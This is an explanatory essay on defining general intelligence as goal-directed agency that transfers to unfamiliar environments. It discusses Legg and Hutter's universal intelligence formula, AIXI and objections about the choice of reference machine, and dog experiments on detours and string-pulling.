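# Defining general intelligence as goal-directed agency that transfers to unfamiliar environments

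## What the definition says and which question it is meant to replace

General intelligence is the capacity to deal competently with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about a century over what it consists of. One family of definitions considers only behaviour, not a system's inner workings or what it is made of. Under the plainest of these, called the agency definition here, a system has general intelligence if it is an agent that pursues goals and continues to pursue them competently in unfamiliar environments. People and dogs are the usual examples. The definition has no single author. In 1992 W. L. Johnson was already calling for one that would suit "machines as well as humans or even dogs", a line that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

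Suppose a woman and her dog, both hungry, get off a train in a town that neither knows. The woman looks for a main street, reads the shop signs and perhaps asks someone. The dog follows a smell to the bins behind a bakery. Both have shown a little general intelligence under the agency definition, because each had a goal, to eat, and achieved it in an unfamiliar place.

### There is an agent

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. For example, a dog that smells bread can walk a few yards, which makes the smell stronger or weaker. The dog's environment is everything it interacts with, such as streets, bins and passers-by. A thermometer is not an agent because it registers the temperature but doesn't choose any actions in response.

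Computer scientists use the word more loosely than this, and inconsistently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that it still has no standard definition after about fifty years of use in the field. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition adds that the agent has "its own agenda" and acts to change what it will sense later.

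*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter account of agency with four conditions: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adjusts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. An ordinary thermostat arguably meets all four, so even this account does not exclude much more. If a thermostat can be an agent, the definition must rely mostly on its other clauses to identify general intelligence.

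It isn't always clear where to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feels their way with a stick and the boundary can be drawn around the person alone or around the person and the stick. This is rarely a problem with dogs, but it matters more for a computer program that calls other programs, because a judgment about the whole system may not hold for any one part.

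### It pursues goals

A goal is an outcome that behaviour aims at. The agent may have the goal itself, as the dog does when it wants food, or a tester may assign it, for example by setting a puzzle. Legg and Hutter include goals in the definition because, they argue, nobody could observe intelligence in something that had no objective, and such intelligence would have no practical consequence. They concede that something without an objective might still be intelligent "in an abstract sense".

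They then need a way to tell the agent its goal, which is hard to do in words if the agent is a dog rather than a person. Like animal trainers, they use a reward signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broader sense it is whatever the trainer has decided to give treats for. A tester can therefore set almost any task without using language.

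The problem is that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, as Abel and colleagues point out. On this view, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether talk of goals helps explain what the system does. If someone fences off the bakery's bins, the dog will look for a way round, which an observer could predict from knowing that it wants food but not from knowing only its earlier route. The rock would stop at the same fence. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of any principle for attributing goals as arbitrary. That seems too strong for the dog, but for systems less like dogs, two sensible observers could disagree about whether there is a goal and which goal it is.

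The clause does not require the agent to have a mental life like ours. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that crosses a room and does complicated things in it without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

### Its competence carries over to unfamiliar environments

Transfer occurs when an agent competently uses in one situation what it learned or had built in for another. Teachers routinely test for it. Amii's *What is Intelligence?* gives the example of checking whether a student understands a mathematical concept by setting problems that require it but are not quite like any from the lessons.

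An environment is unfamiliar when neither the agent's experience nor its design or evolution prepared it for that environment specifically. Parts of it may still be familiar. The town is new to both the woman and the dog, but she has seen shop signs before, and dogs evolved to follow smells to food. How much general intelligence they showed by finding food therefore depends on how much of the town was really new to them.

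Humans show more impressive transfer over longer periods. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites how humans evolved on the African savannah and then used clothing, shelter, farming and navigation to settle deserts, tundra, tropical forest and oceanic islands. But human transfer has limits too. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) list interstellar space, the deep sea and "the middle of the sky" among the places that would quickly defeat almost all our plans. No finite agent succeeds at every goal in every environment, and even a very simple one succeeds at some. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a great many dimensions.

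Speed also matters, because an agent that tries actions at random may eventually find the bakery if it has unlimited time. Legg and Hutter raise this objection to definitions that count only what an agent can eventually learn. Success in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, and immediate success may just reflect experience, so they care about how quickly the agent adapts, given the problem.

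### Where the definition comes from

The emphasis on novelty is older than computer science. James Drever's *A Dictionary of Psychology* (1952) described intelligence as an ability to "meet novel situations, or to learn to do so, by new adaptive responses". Drever thought intelligence was indefinable and offered this as one of the two least unsatisfactory attempts at a definition.

Drever's entry is one of the 70-odd definitions that Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found that intelligence is usually defined as a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, that it is related to success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined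 these recurring features into a single definition, in which intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already expressed the same idea as a mathematical formula.

Drever wrote that intelligence is present, in its lowest terms, where an animal or human is "aware, however dimly" of how its behaviour bears on an objective. Legg and Hutter's restatement drops the awareness and keeps only the ability to choose actions that achieve the objective, which makes the definition behavioural.

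The other change is that "novel situations" became "a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter treat the two as equivalent because nobody can anticipate everything in a wide enough range. That is usually true, but a machine's builders could foresee a thousand environments and write a separate routine for each. The machine would then cope with a wide range of environments, none of them unfamiliar to it in the sense above. The agency definition, like Drever's, requires novelty. Some recent psychologists require it too. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence, for both humans and machines, by the maximal capacity to complete novel goals.

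The idea of replacing a question about minds with one about performance comes from elsewhere. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?", called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and put a test in its place: could a machine, answering typed questions, pass for a human? He did not want to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, because that would make the answer a matter for an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. (Legg and Hutter's method does look rather like a poll, if a poll of experts. Their defence is that no definition is objectively the correct one, but some are more concise, precise and general than others.)

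Like Turing's test, the agency definition replaces the question of whether a machine can think with a question about its behavior, but the evidence is the pursuit of goals in unfamiliar environments instead of conversation. A dog can therefore show some intelligence under this definition, though it would fail Turing's test because it can't converse. The definition also meets a common complaint, recorded by Legg and Hutter, that Turing's test measures humanness, since a machine taking it would have reason to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic.

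### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" differently. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He called the common factor behind these correlations *g*, for general intelligence. A person's results on a varied set of tests give an estimate of that person's *g*.

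*g* is a statistical fact about how the members of a group differ. If everyone in a population could farm, navigate, do algebra and console a friend, and all were exactly equal in ability, their test scores would not vary. There would be no correlations between scores and therefore no *g*, even though each person would be broadly competent. The agency definition concerns this breadth of competence in a single system, so it can apply even when only one such system exists.

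The confusion matters most when somebody gives a machine an IQ test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on these tests, but think it would be a mistake to conclude much from that. A good score may go along with wider abilities in humans, but nothing guarantees the same link in a machine. Legg and Hutter similarly argued in 2007 that a computer with separate algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies could get a respectable IQ score while being next to useless at anything else.

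Such a machine would be a narrow system, competent only at the tasks for which someone built or trained it, though evolution can also produce narrow systems. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the smartest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a board in plain view of its cameras.

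Deep Blue also shows why we need to distinguish capability from generality. Capability is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, and generality is how evenly its successes are spread across different kinds of problem. Deep Blue was highly capable, but only at chess. A dog has modest capability across a wider range of problems, and the agency definition doesn't require an agent to reach human level at anything. There is no settled way to measure that range. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, only the rough idea that a more general intelligence can predict and steer in a wider range of environments.

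### Three claims to test

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies a method from the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap for replacing a vague everyday concept with a sharper one. Carnap held that such a replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not clearly right or wrong. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, and zoology was better for it. So the agency definition need not be rejected because it classifies a single case oddly, though this does count against it unless the definition has some benefit that makes up for it. If it classified too many cases oddly, it would be defining something other than intelligence.

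People who use the agency definition may be making any of three claims, and they do not always keep them apart.

The necessity claim is that a system must meet all three conditions to have general intelligence. A broadly competent system without goals would be a counterexample, if one exists. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) raises this worry about Legg and Hutter's definition, because it is unclear how the definition applies to intelligent behaviour without a well-defined environment, goal or reward. Abel and colleagues, whose paper is about agency, leave open whether intelligence requires it.

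The sufficiency claim is that anything meeting the conditions has general intelligence. David Fogel came close to stating it in 1995, in a line from Legg and Hutter's collection that counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour adapts so as to "meet goals in a range of environments". A thermostat in a caravan is a possible counterexample, because it can hold a set temperature in many places but does not seem generally intelligent. The natural reply is that these environments are all alike in the only respect that matters to the thermostat, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as "unfamiliar".

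The idleness claim is that once we know how well a system pursues goals in unfamiliar environments, asking whether it is "really" intelligent is not worthwhile. Part of its appeal is that the standard for "real" intelligence tends to change. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability once thought uniquely human. A definition fixed in advance would at least make these changes visible. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* also quotes an argument from consistency that we credit other people with general intelligence based on their behaviour and conversation, without looking inside their heads, so we should treat machines the same way.

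Legg and Hutter hold that whether a system understands what it is doing is "of no practical concern" if its performance would be the same either way. They may well be right for their stated aim, which is to build powerful and flexible machines. The woman at the station has a different aim. She is wondering whether her dog understands that they are lost, so she can accept the claim for building machines and still reject it for her own question.

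## A formal version: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The phrase "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" doesn't specify how wide the range should be, or how to compare an agent that does very well in one environment with an agent that does passably in many. Legg and Hutter answer both questions with a formula that adds up an agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones. They call the total the agent's universal intelligence.

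The formula is the best-known attempt to make something close to the agency definition exact. It also helps critics, who can usually restate a vague worry about the definition's wording as a specific objection to one of the symbols.

### The loop and the Two Coins Game

The agent and the environment take turns. First the environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and then the agent replies with an action from a fixed list. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of perceptions and actions. An environment, written μ, is a similar rule for perceptions. Neither rule refers to the internal workings of the agent or environment, and Legg and Hutter allow π to be a program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

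Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best plan is to guess one every round. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing two pays better, and an intelligent player would notice the frequent heads and switch.

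The agent learns its goal from rewards, as a dog does from treats. Making reward part of the agent's perception also simplifies the mathematics, because specifying an environment then specifies a goal too. Playing chess to win and playing chess to lose are two different environments, so a sum over environments also covers goals. Legg and Hutter concede that a separate goal system, which would observe the state of the environment and give out rewards, would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for convenience. They don't want it inside the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs.

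One drawback of this arrangement is that it counts only success at the tester's goals. A cat that could open a latch but doesn't care about the food behind it gets the same score as a cat that couldn't open it.

### From rewards to a score

A game with no end needs some rule for comparing early rewards with late ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn about 0.9 a turn and sticks to it. Another explores for 80 turns, earning about 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at around turn 640 and leads from then on, so which agent is better depends on how much weight the tester gives to later rewards.

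The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying by 0.95 for each turn of delay. At that rate an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and whatever the rate, some task will require planning further. Legg and Hutter want a single measure that doesn't require choosing a discount rate, so they include only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Any preference for early or late rewards is then part of the environment itself. The value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the agent's expected total reward there.

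The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays out a dollar at a time forever. Suppose it instead pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing one head gives V = 0.5, always guessing two heads gives 0.25, and guessing at random gives 0.33.

### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter define their "wide range" as every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, subject to the limit on total reward. This includes games of chance, because a very short program can give the probability of a fair coin toss even though no program can predict the result.

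There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter turn to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although a polynomial exists that fits those four numbers perfectly and gives 58 next. If expecting the simple pattern is intelligent, a measure of intelligence should on the whole reward it.

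They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, known as the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop will print it. A long string without any pattern has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will do. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over all the environments:

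Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An example shows why the sum matters more than any one term. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and if the player says no, the questioner keeps it. The questioner then does the same with each of the other notes. By the thirteenth, a sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The same game without the shooting takes fewer bits to describe, so it has more weight in the sum, and the sensible player does better in that version.

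Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that Occam's razor is a rule about answers, while the programs in this sum are more like exam questions. Longer programs tend to be harder, so arguably they should carry more weight. But he recognises that weights can't keep growing with program length, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero. As a result, a few lucky moves in an easy environment can still count for more than good play in a very hard one.

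No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real dog or program. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and leave a practical test to later work, which might generate environments at random and try agents out in them.

### AIXI and some lesser agents

The formula ranks simple agents much as one would hope. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and usually picks the best, does better in almost every environment. If it also remembers the turn before last, it can master a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". If it can look two turns ahead, it will learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down brings sixteen times the reward for resting at the bottom on the same turn. Deep Blue ranks below even the simplest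 of these table-based programs, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, ranks highest. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability based on the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Before each action, it updates those probabilities using everything that has happened so far, considers all possible futures, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI ranks first because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from its mathematics. Roughly speaking, AIXI is the agent that would make the sum as large as possible.

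### A worked example

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a made-up example with three shows how it works. The specialist below performs perfectly in environment A and very badly in the other two, while the generalist performs fairly well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
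| **Total (Υ)** | | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

The specialist scores slightly higher, which is awkward for a measure of general intelligence. Deep Blue scored badly because chess takes many bits to describe, but a specialist in a very simple task can score well.

Now suppose that A has complexity 3 and B has complexity 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244, so the generalist now ranks higher. The agents and environments are the same, and only the lengths of the two descriptions have changed. Those lengths depend on the reference machine, because A can have a shorter program than B on one machine and a longer one on another.

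### Who chooses the reference machine?

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first runs a suitable translation program, so changing machines can increase K by at most the translator's length. An extra 200 bits hardly matter for a string that needs a million. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. The example above needed a shift of one bit in each direction.

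Hibbard proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen environment, a designer can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other environment needs a program that begins with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have a weight as small as the designer wants. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to one half, which is about the highest score available on that machine, and the table-keeper scores far lower.

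Hutter himself later strengthened the objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). AIXI takes its initial beliefs from the weights, so a strange reference machine gives it strange beliefs. For any behaviour that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, some reference machine makes AIXI think it very likely that the first departure from that behaviour will send it to "hell", where reward is zero for ever. AIXI then does nothing as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so, so it never finds out that the belief is false.

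With a bad enough choice of behaviour, an AIXI built on one machine can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on another. The trick also works in reverse. For any computable behaviour there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as anything can, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing. They conclude that the intelligence measure is "entirely subjective". (In 2007, Legg and Hutter had listed "objective" among its properties.)

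Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the task is to predict a computable sequence of digits, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the next digit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

The simplest reply is to allow only sensible reference machines, and Legg and Hutter suggested limiting how complicated the machine may be. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they found that the order of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural machine they chose. They are probably right about many of those simple agents, because when one agent does at least as well as another in practically every environment, hardly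 any choice of weights will reverse their order. But when each agent does better in some environments, the order can depend on the weights. Most of the comparisons people care about are of this kind, including the one between the woman and her dog.

It has also proved hard to say which machines are sensible. Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged ones are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for naturalness. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate one another. He hoped the probabilities would settle into a stable distribution, but showed that no such distribution exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some approved machine would still leave open which machine to approve.

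Others would rather fix the agent. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong post, denies that there is one correct set of starting beliefs. The commenter suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try things, so that it learns it isn't in hell. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a similar remedy called Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. Either might well correct AIXI's false beliefs, although exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. But neither fixes the measure, because the agent's score is still a sum whose weights someone had to choose.

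### Choosing the weights openly

Weighting all environments equally doesn't solve the problem either. Hibbard considered a finite version of the measure in which no environment ever returns to an earlier state and all environments of the same size count equally. Every agent then gets the same score, because past observations don't help it predict what comes next. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments with some regularity. Hibbard proposed taking that regularity from our own world, by writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and setting upper and lower limits on their length. The resulting measure can no longer be called universal, but the source of its standard is explicit.

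Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, leaves the choice of weights to whoever does the measuring. His "pragmatic general intelligence" uses one distribution to weight environments and another to weight goals within each environment. An agent's score is its expected performance across both, over periods of time that suit the goals. Goals are again separate from environments, so finding food in a strange town and finding the police station there can have different weights.

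In this version, the woman and the dog can't be ranked until someone specifies the distributions. The dog ranks higher if most of the weight is on following scents, and the woman does if most of it is on reading timetables. The original formula also depended on weights, but they were hidden in the choice of a computer, whereas here they must be written down, so people can at least argue about them.

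Goertzel also has an "efficient" version, which divides performance by the computing resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter had already rejected this kind of adjustment. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They seem right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", though an engineer who needs to limit computing use may prefer Goertzel's measure.

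In _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, Bennett (2025) argues that choosing better weights doesn't address the deeper problem. He calls Legg and Hutter's measure "highly subjective" because it treats intelligence as a property of software alone. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the result counts as success depends on the environment, which includes the people judging it. A program that succeeds may fail if the hardware or the judges change, so Bennett thinks claims about the program alone are pointless. He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

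Bennett would measure how adaptable the whole system is, body included. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This comparison needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The dog can track a scent that the woman can't, and she can read a sign that the dog can't, so neither ranks above the other. The ranking also depends on what counts as completing a task. In the three-environment example, if the pass mark is 0.5, the generalist completes everything the specialist does and two more tasks. If the pass mark is 0.7, the generalist completes nothing and the specialist ranks higher.

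### A billion dollars

Bennett objects that the formula leaves out too much about the agent, but a more common complaint is that the definition counts advantages other than intelligence. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a forum post, points out that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase its author's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without making the author any more intelligent in the usual sense. Physical strength, good looks and powerful friends would help too. On this view, Legg and Hutter have defined something more like competence or power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, uses dictators to make the same point, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

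A commenter on the forum post replies that wealth is part of the state of the world. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and it brings nothing else to each environment. Some environments may start the agent with a billion dollars, but they do so for every agent. By the same reasoning, Stalin would have to get off the train in the strange town without the party or the secret police, and it is much less obvious that he would do better there than anyone else.

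The poster replies that charisma and strength, unlike money, seem to belong to the person, just as wits do. The commenter accepts that an algorithm could have social skills built in, but thinks it makes no sense to call one algorithm physically stronger than another, and concludes that strength belongs to the environment, along with the rest of the agent's body.

This protects the formula, but it helps less with the one-sentence definition that people usually quote. The post's author fairly complains that the sentence doesn't mention any of these assumptions. The agency definition needs the same stipulation, or it would count a bank balance as intelligence. The stipulation is a bit strange for animals, because it makes a dog's nose part of the dog's surroundings, and no experimenter can test the dog without its nose.

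The post also suggests a different way to distinguish intelligence from money and muscle. Intelligence helps an agent choose good plans as well as carry them out, while money and muscle mainly help it carry out whatever plans it has, even bad ones. This distinction matches ordinary usage better, but it requires looking at how the agent arrives at its plans, which a behavioural definition was supposed to avoid.

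### Breadth is not unfamiliarity

The formula's most important gap for the agency definition is that it has no term for unfamiliarity. Legg and Hutter meant their wide range of environments to cover Drever's novel situations, but K(μ) depends only on the environment and the reference machine, and V(π, μ) depends only on what happens from the first turn onwards. The sum doesn't account for what the agent has already encountered or what its designers prepared it for.

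Suppose the Two Coins Game has the shrinking payouts and bent coins that each land heads nine times in ten. A veteran of this game guesses two from the start and has V = 0.81. A newcomer sensibly guesses one for three rounds, notices all the heads, and switches to two. By then most of the money is gone, so the newcomer has V = 0.26. The veteran scores higher even though it was the newcomer who adapted to something unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter distinguish experience from intelligence, but their formula doesn't separate the two.

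An agent can score well without preparing for every environment, which weakens their natural defence that no agent can have experience of infinitely many. It is true that none can, and that a habit learned from one set of coins will lose money when the next set is bent the other way, unless the first observation reveals the difference. But Hibbard notes that a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Leike and Hutter show that an agent could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for some number of opening turns and then doing anything at all. The list of stored moves would be absurdly long, but the agent would get a nearly perfect score without working anything out during the test.

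The formula comes close to requiring unfamiliarity in one respect, since the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to find out from its observations and rewards. For an agent that starts with no relevant knowledge, this amounts to coping with the unfamiliar. For any other agent, the tester needs to know its history as well as its score to judge how unfamiliar the environments were. Legg and Hutter touch on this when they discuss a practical test, where they would reset the agent's memory so that it couldn't learn the order of the environments. A reset would remove what the agent had learned during the test, but not what evolution or a programmer had built in.

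## Dogs: what experiments show about transfer to new situations

A dog comes to an experiment with years of experience of fences, doors and people who drop food, as well as whatever evolution and selective breeding have built into it. Experimenters can't remove any of this the way a tester can reset a program's memory, so they look for a problem that the dog has probably never met and watch how it copes.

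### Setting a task without words

Osthaus, Lea and Slater (2005), in *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections*, treat a dog's first attempt at a problem as critical, because even an animal that doesn't understand the problem should improve with practice by repeating movements that brought food. Experimenters can also train a dog on one version of a problem and then change the set-up. The dog should do worse if it learned only a movement, but about as well as before if it learned why the movement works.

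The people in the room can also spoil a test. Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising. Dogs are very good at reading people, so the risk is greater with them than with most animals. Osthaus and colleagues kept each owner behind the dog and didn't say in advance that the problem involved string. In *Impact of Training Discipline and Experience on Inhibitory Control and Cognitive Performance*, the experimenter called each dog once, by name, in a neutral voice.

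A harder problem is that nobody can tell a dog what the task is. A tester can ask a person to pull the string with food on it and leave the other one alone, but a dog has to work out what the tester wants while attempting the task. If the dog fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not know that the task calls for it.

Food that the dog can see helps, because the dog already wants it. Practice helps too, and the experimenter who used the neutral voice first let the dogs fetch food from a bowl with no barrier. But the tester has to teach the dog the problem without teaching it the solution. Practice can easily teach both, and for some problems they are almost the same.

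### Getting round a fence

In a detour task, a barrier blocks the direct path to food and the animal has to go round it. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tried this with dogs about a century ago. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that a small wire fence became very difficult to get round when he put the food directly behind it. The dog kept pushing at the wire, although the way round was visible.

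*The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* later timed wolves and dogs that lived in packs as they went round a fence to reach food. On the first trial the dogs took 34 seconds on average and the wolves took 22, and two dogs failed to get round within the minute allowed. The dogs spent 19 of those 34 seconds at the fence near the food. On the second trial the experimenters opened a shortcut, which every dog used and four wolves ignored. On the third trial the wolves took 10 seconds and the dogs took 33, and the dogs spent more than half of their time at the fence in front of the food. The dogs seem to have learned little from their first detour.

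Dogs also make mistakes when a route they have learned changes. Experimenters gave 50 pet dogs a straight barrier with a gap at one end, and 80% went the right way on the first trial. The gap was then moved to the other end, where the dogs could clearly see it. Of 30 dogs that had run through the old gap only twice, 29 still followed the old route. In their review of research on dog cognition, *In what sense are dogs special*, Lea and Osthaus (2018) call this perseveration and describe it as a persistent obstacle to good performance on detours.

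These dogs transferred a habit of repeating what had worked last time to a situation where the gap had moved. They would probably have done better if they had never seen the barrier. The agency definition requires competent use of past learning, so this counts against the dogs, even though the same habit must serve them well where gaps stay in place.

Dogs look much better over longer distances. In *Guide dogs' navigation after a single journey*, 16 of 23 guide dogs managed a detour round an obstacle on a route they had travelled only once. Most of the errors were unrelated to the detour. For example, five dogs continued along the pavement where they should have crossed an avenue. Only one dog kept trying to go through the obstacle. Guide dogs have a lot of relevant training, but Lea and Osthaus also cite experiments in which other dogs reached a known place by a new route, in some cases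 blindfolded.

Dogs that can plan a way through a town can probably also plan a way round a few yards of wire. When they fail to reach food on the other side, it is probably because they can't make themselves walk away from food that is right in front of them. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues warn in *The limits of machine intelligence* that this kind of failure is hard to tell from a lack of competence at the task itself.

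A psychologist studying spatial reasoning needs to separate knowing the way round a fence from having the self-control to take it. The distinction matters less for a behavioural definition, because a dog that knows the way but can't leave the fence still doesn't get the reward. But it does affect how we should expect the dog to perform in other situations. A dog with poor self-control should do badly wherever the reward is close and visible, and perhaps quite well where it isn't.

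### Pulling the right string

String-pulling experiments test whether a dog can use a physical connection that it can see. Osthaus and colleagues put a treat inside a transparent box and attached it to a string that ran out through a gap to a wooden block within the dog's reach. Three of the four experiments also included a string with no treat. A trial counted as correct if the dog pulled the baited string all the way out first.

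| Arrangement of strings | Dogs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One string, straight and then diagonal | 16 | All got the treat, but with the diagonal string 13 pawed at least once at the spot nearest the food |
| Two straight strings, 10 or 20 cm apart | 24 | 22 were correct on more than half the trials |
| Two straight strings, 50 cm apart | the same 24 | 16 were correct on more than half |
| Two parallel diagonal strings, with the empty string's end further from the food | 12 | 11 were correct on more than half |
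| Two parallel diagonal strings, with the empty string's end nearer the food | the same 12 | 5 were correct on more than half and 5 on fewer than half |
| Two crossed strings | 12 | None were correct on more than half, and 8 were correct on fewer than half |

With crossed strings, the dogs averaged 7.5 correct trials out of 20, compared with 10 expected by chance, and they didn't improve with practice. A dog that pulls the string ending nearest the food would produce roughly this pattern, because that rule works when the strings are straight and fails when they cross.

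In the experiment with one string, the dogs transferred some of what they had learned. After practising on a short straight string, they were quicker on their first try with a long one than they had been on their first try with the short one. They slowed down again when the string lay diagonally, although the pulling movement was the same. Osthaus and colleagues conclude that the dogs had learned to paw in a certain place and didn't understand what the string was for.

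The two-string experiments show how hard it is to set a task without words. Dogs chose between a string attached to a treat and an empty one, and each trial continued until the dog got the treat. A dog that pulled the empty string first lost only a few seconds. The testers wanted a correct first pull, but the dogs presumably wanted food, which might explain why they didn't bother to be accurate. This doesn't explain why they did worse than chance when the strings were crossed, because a dog that didn't care would have pulled each string about equally often.

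Riemer, Müller and colleagues, in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) can learn to attend to connectivity*, tried to remove the misleading cue of which string end was nearest the treat. They started with 34 border collies and tested 20 that had passed an easier test on a choice between a straight string and a curved one. When the treat was on the curved string, it was equally far from both ends, so picking the nearest end didn't help. As a group the dogs beat chance, but only three of the 20 reached the standard individually. One of those three then solved a broken-string problem the first time it met one, which is the sort of transfer the definition requires. But when the experimenters went back to diagonal strings, with the empty one ending nearer the treat, the dogs seemed unable to ignore the nearer end.

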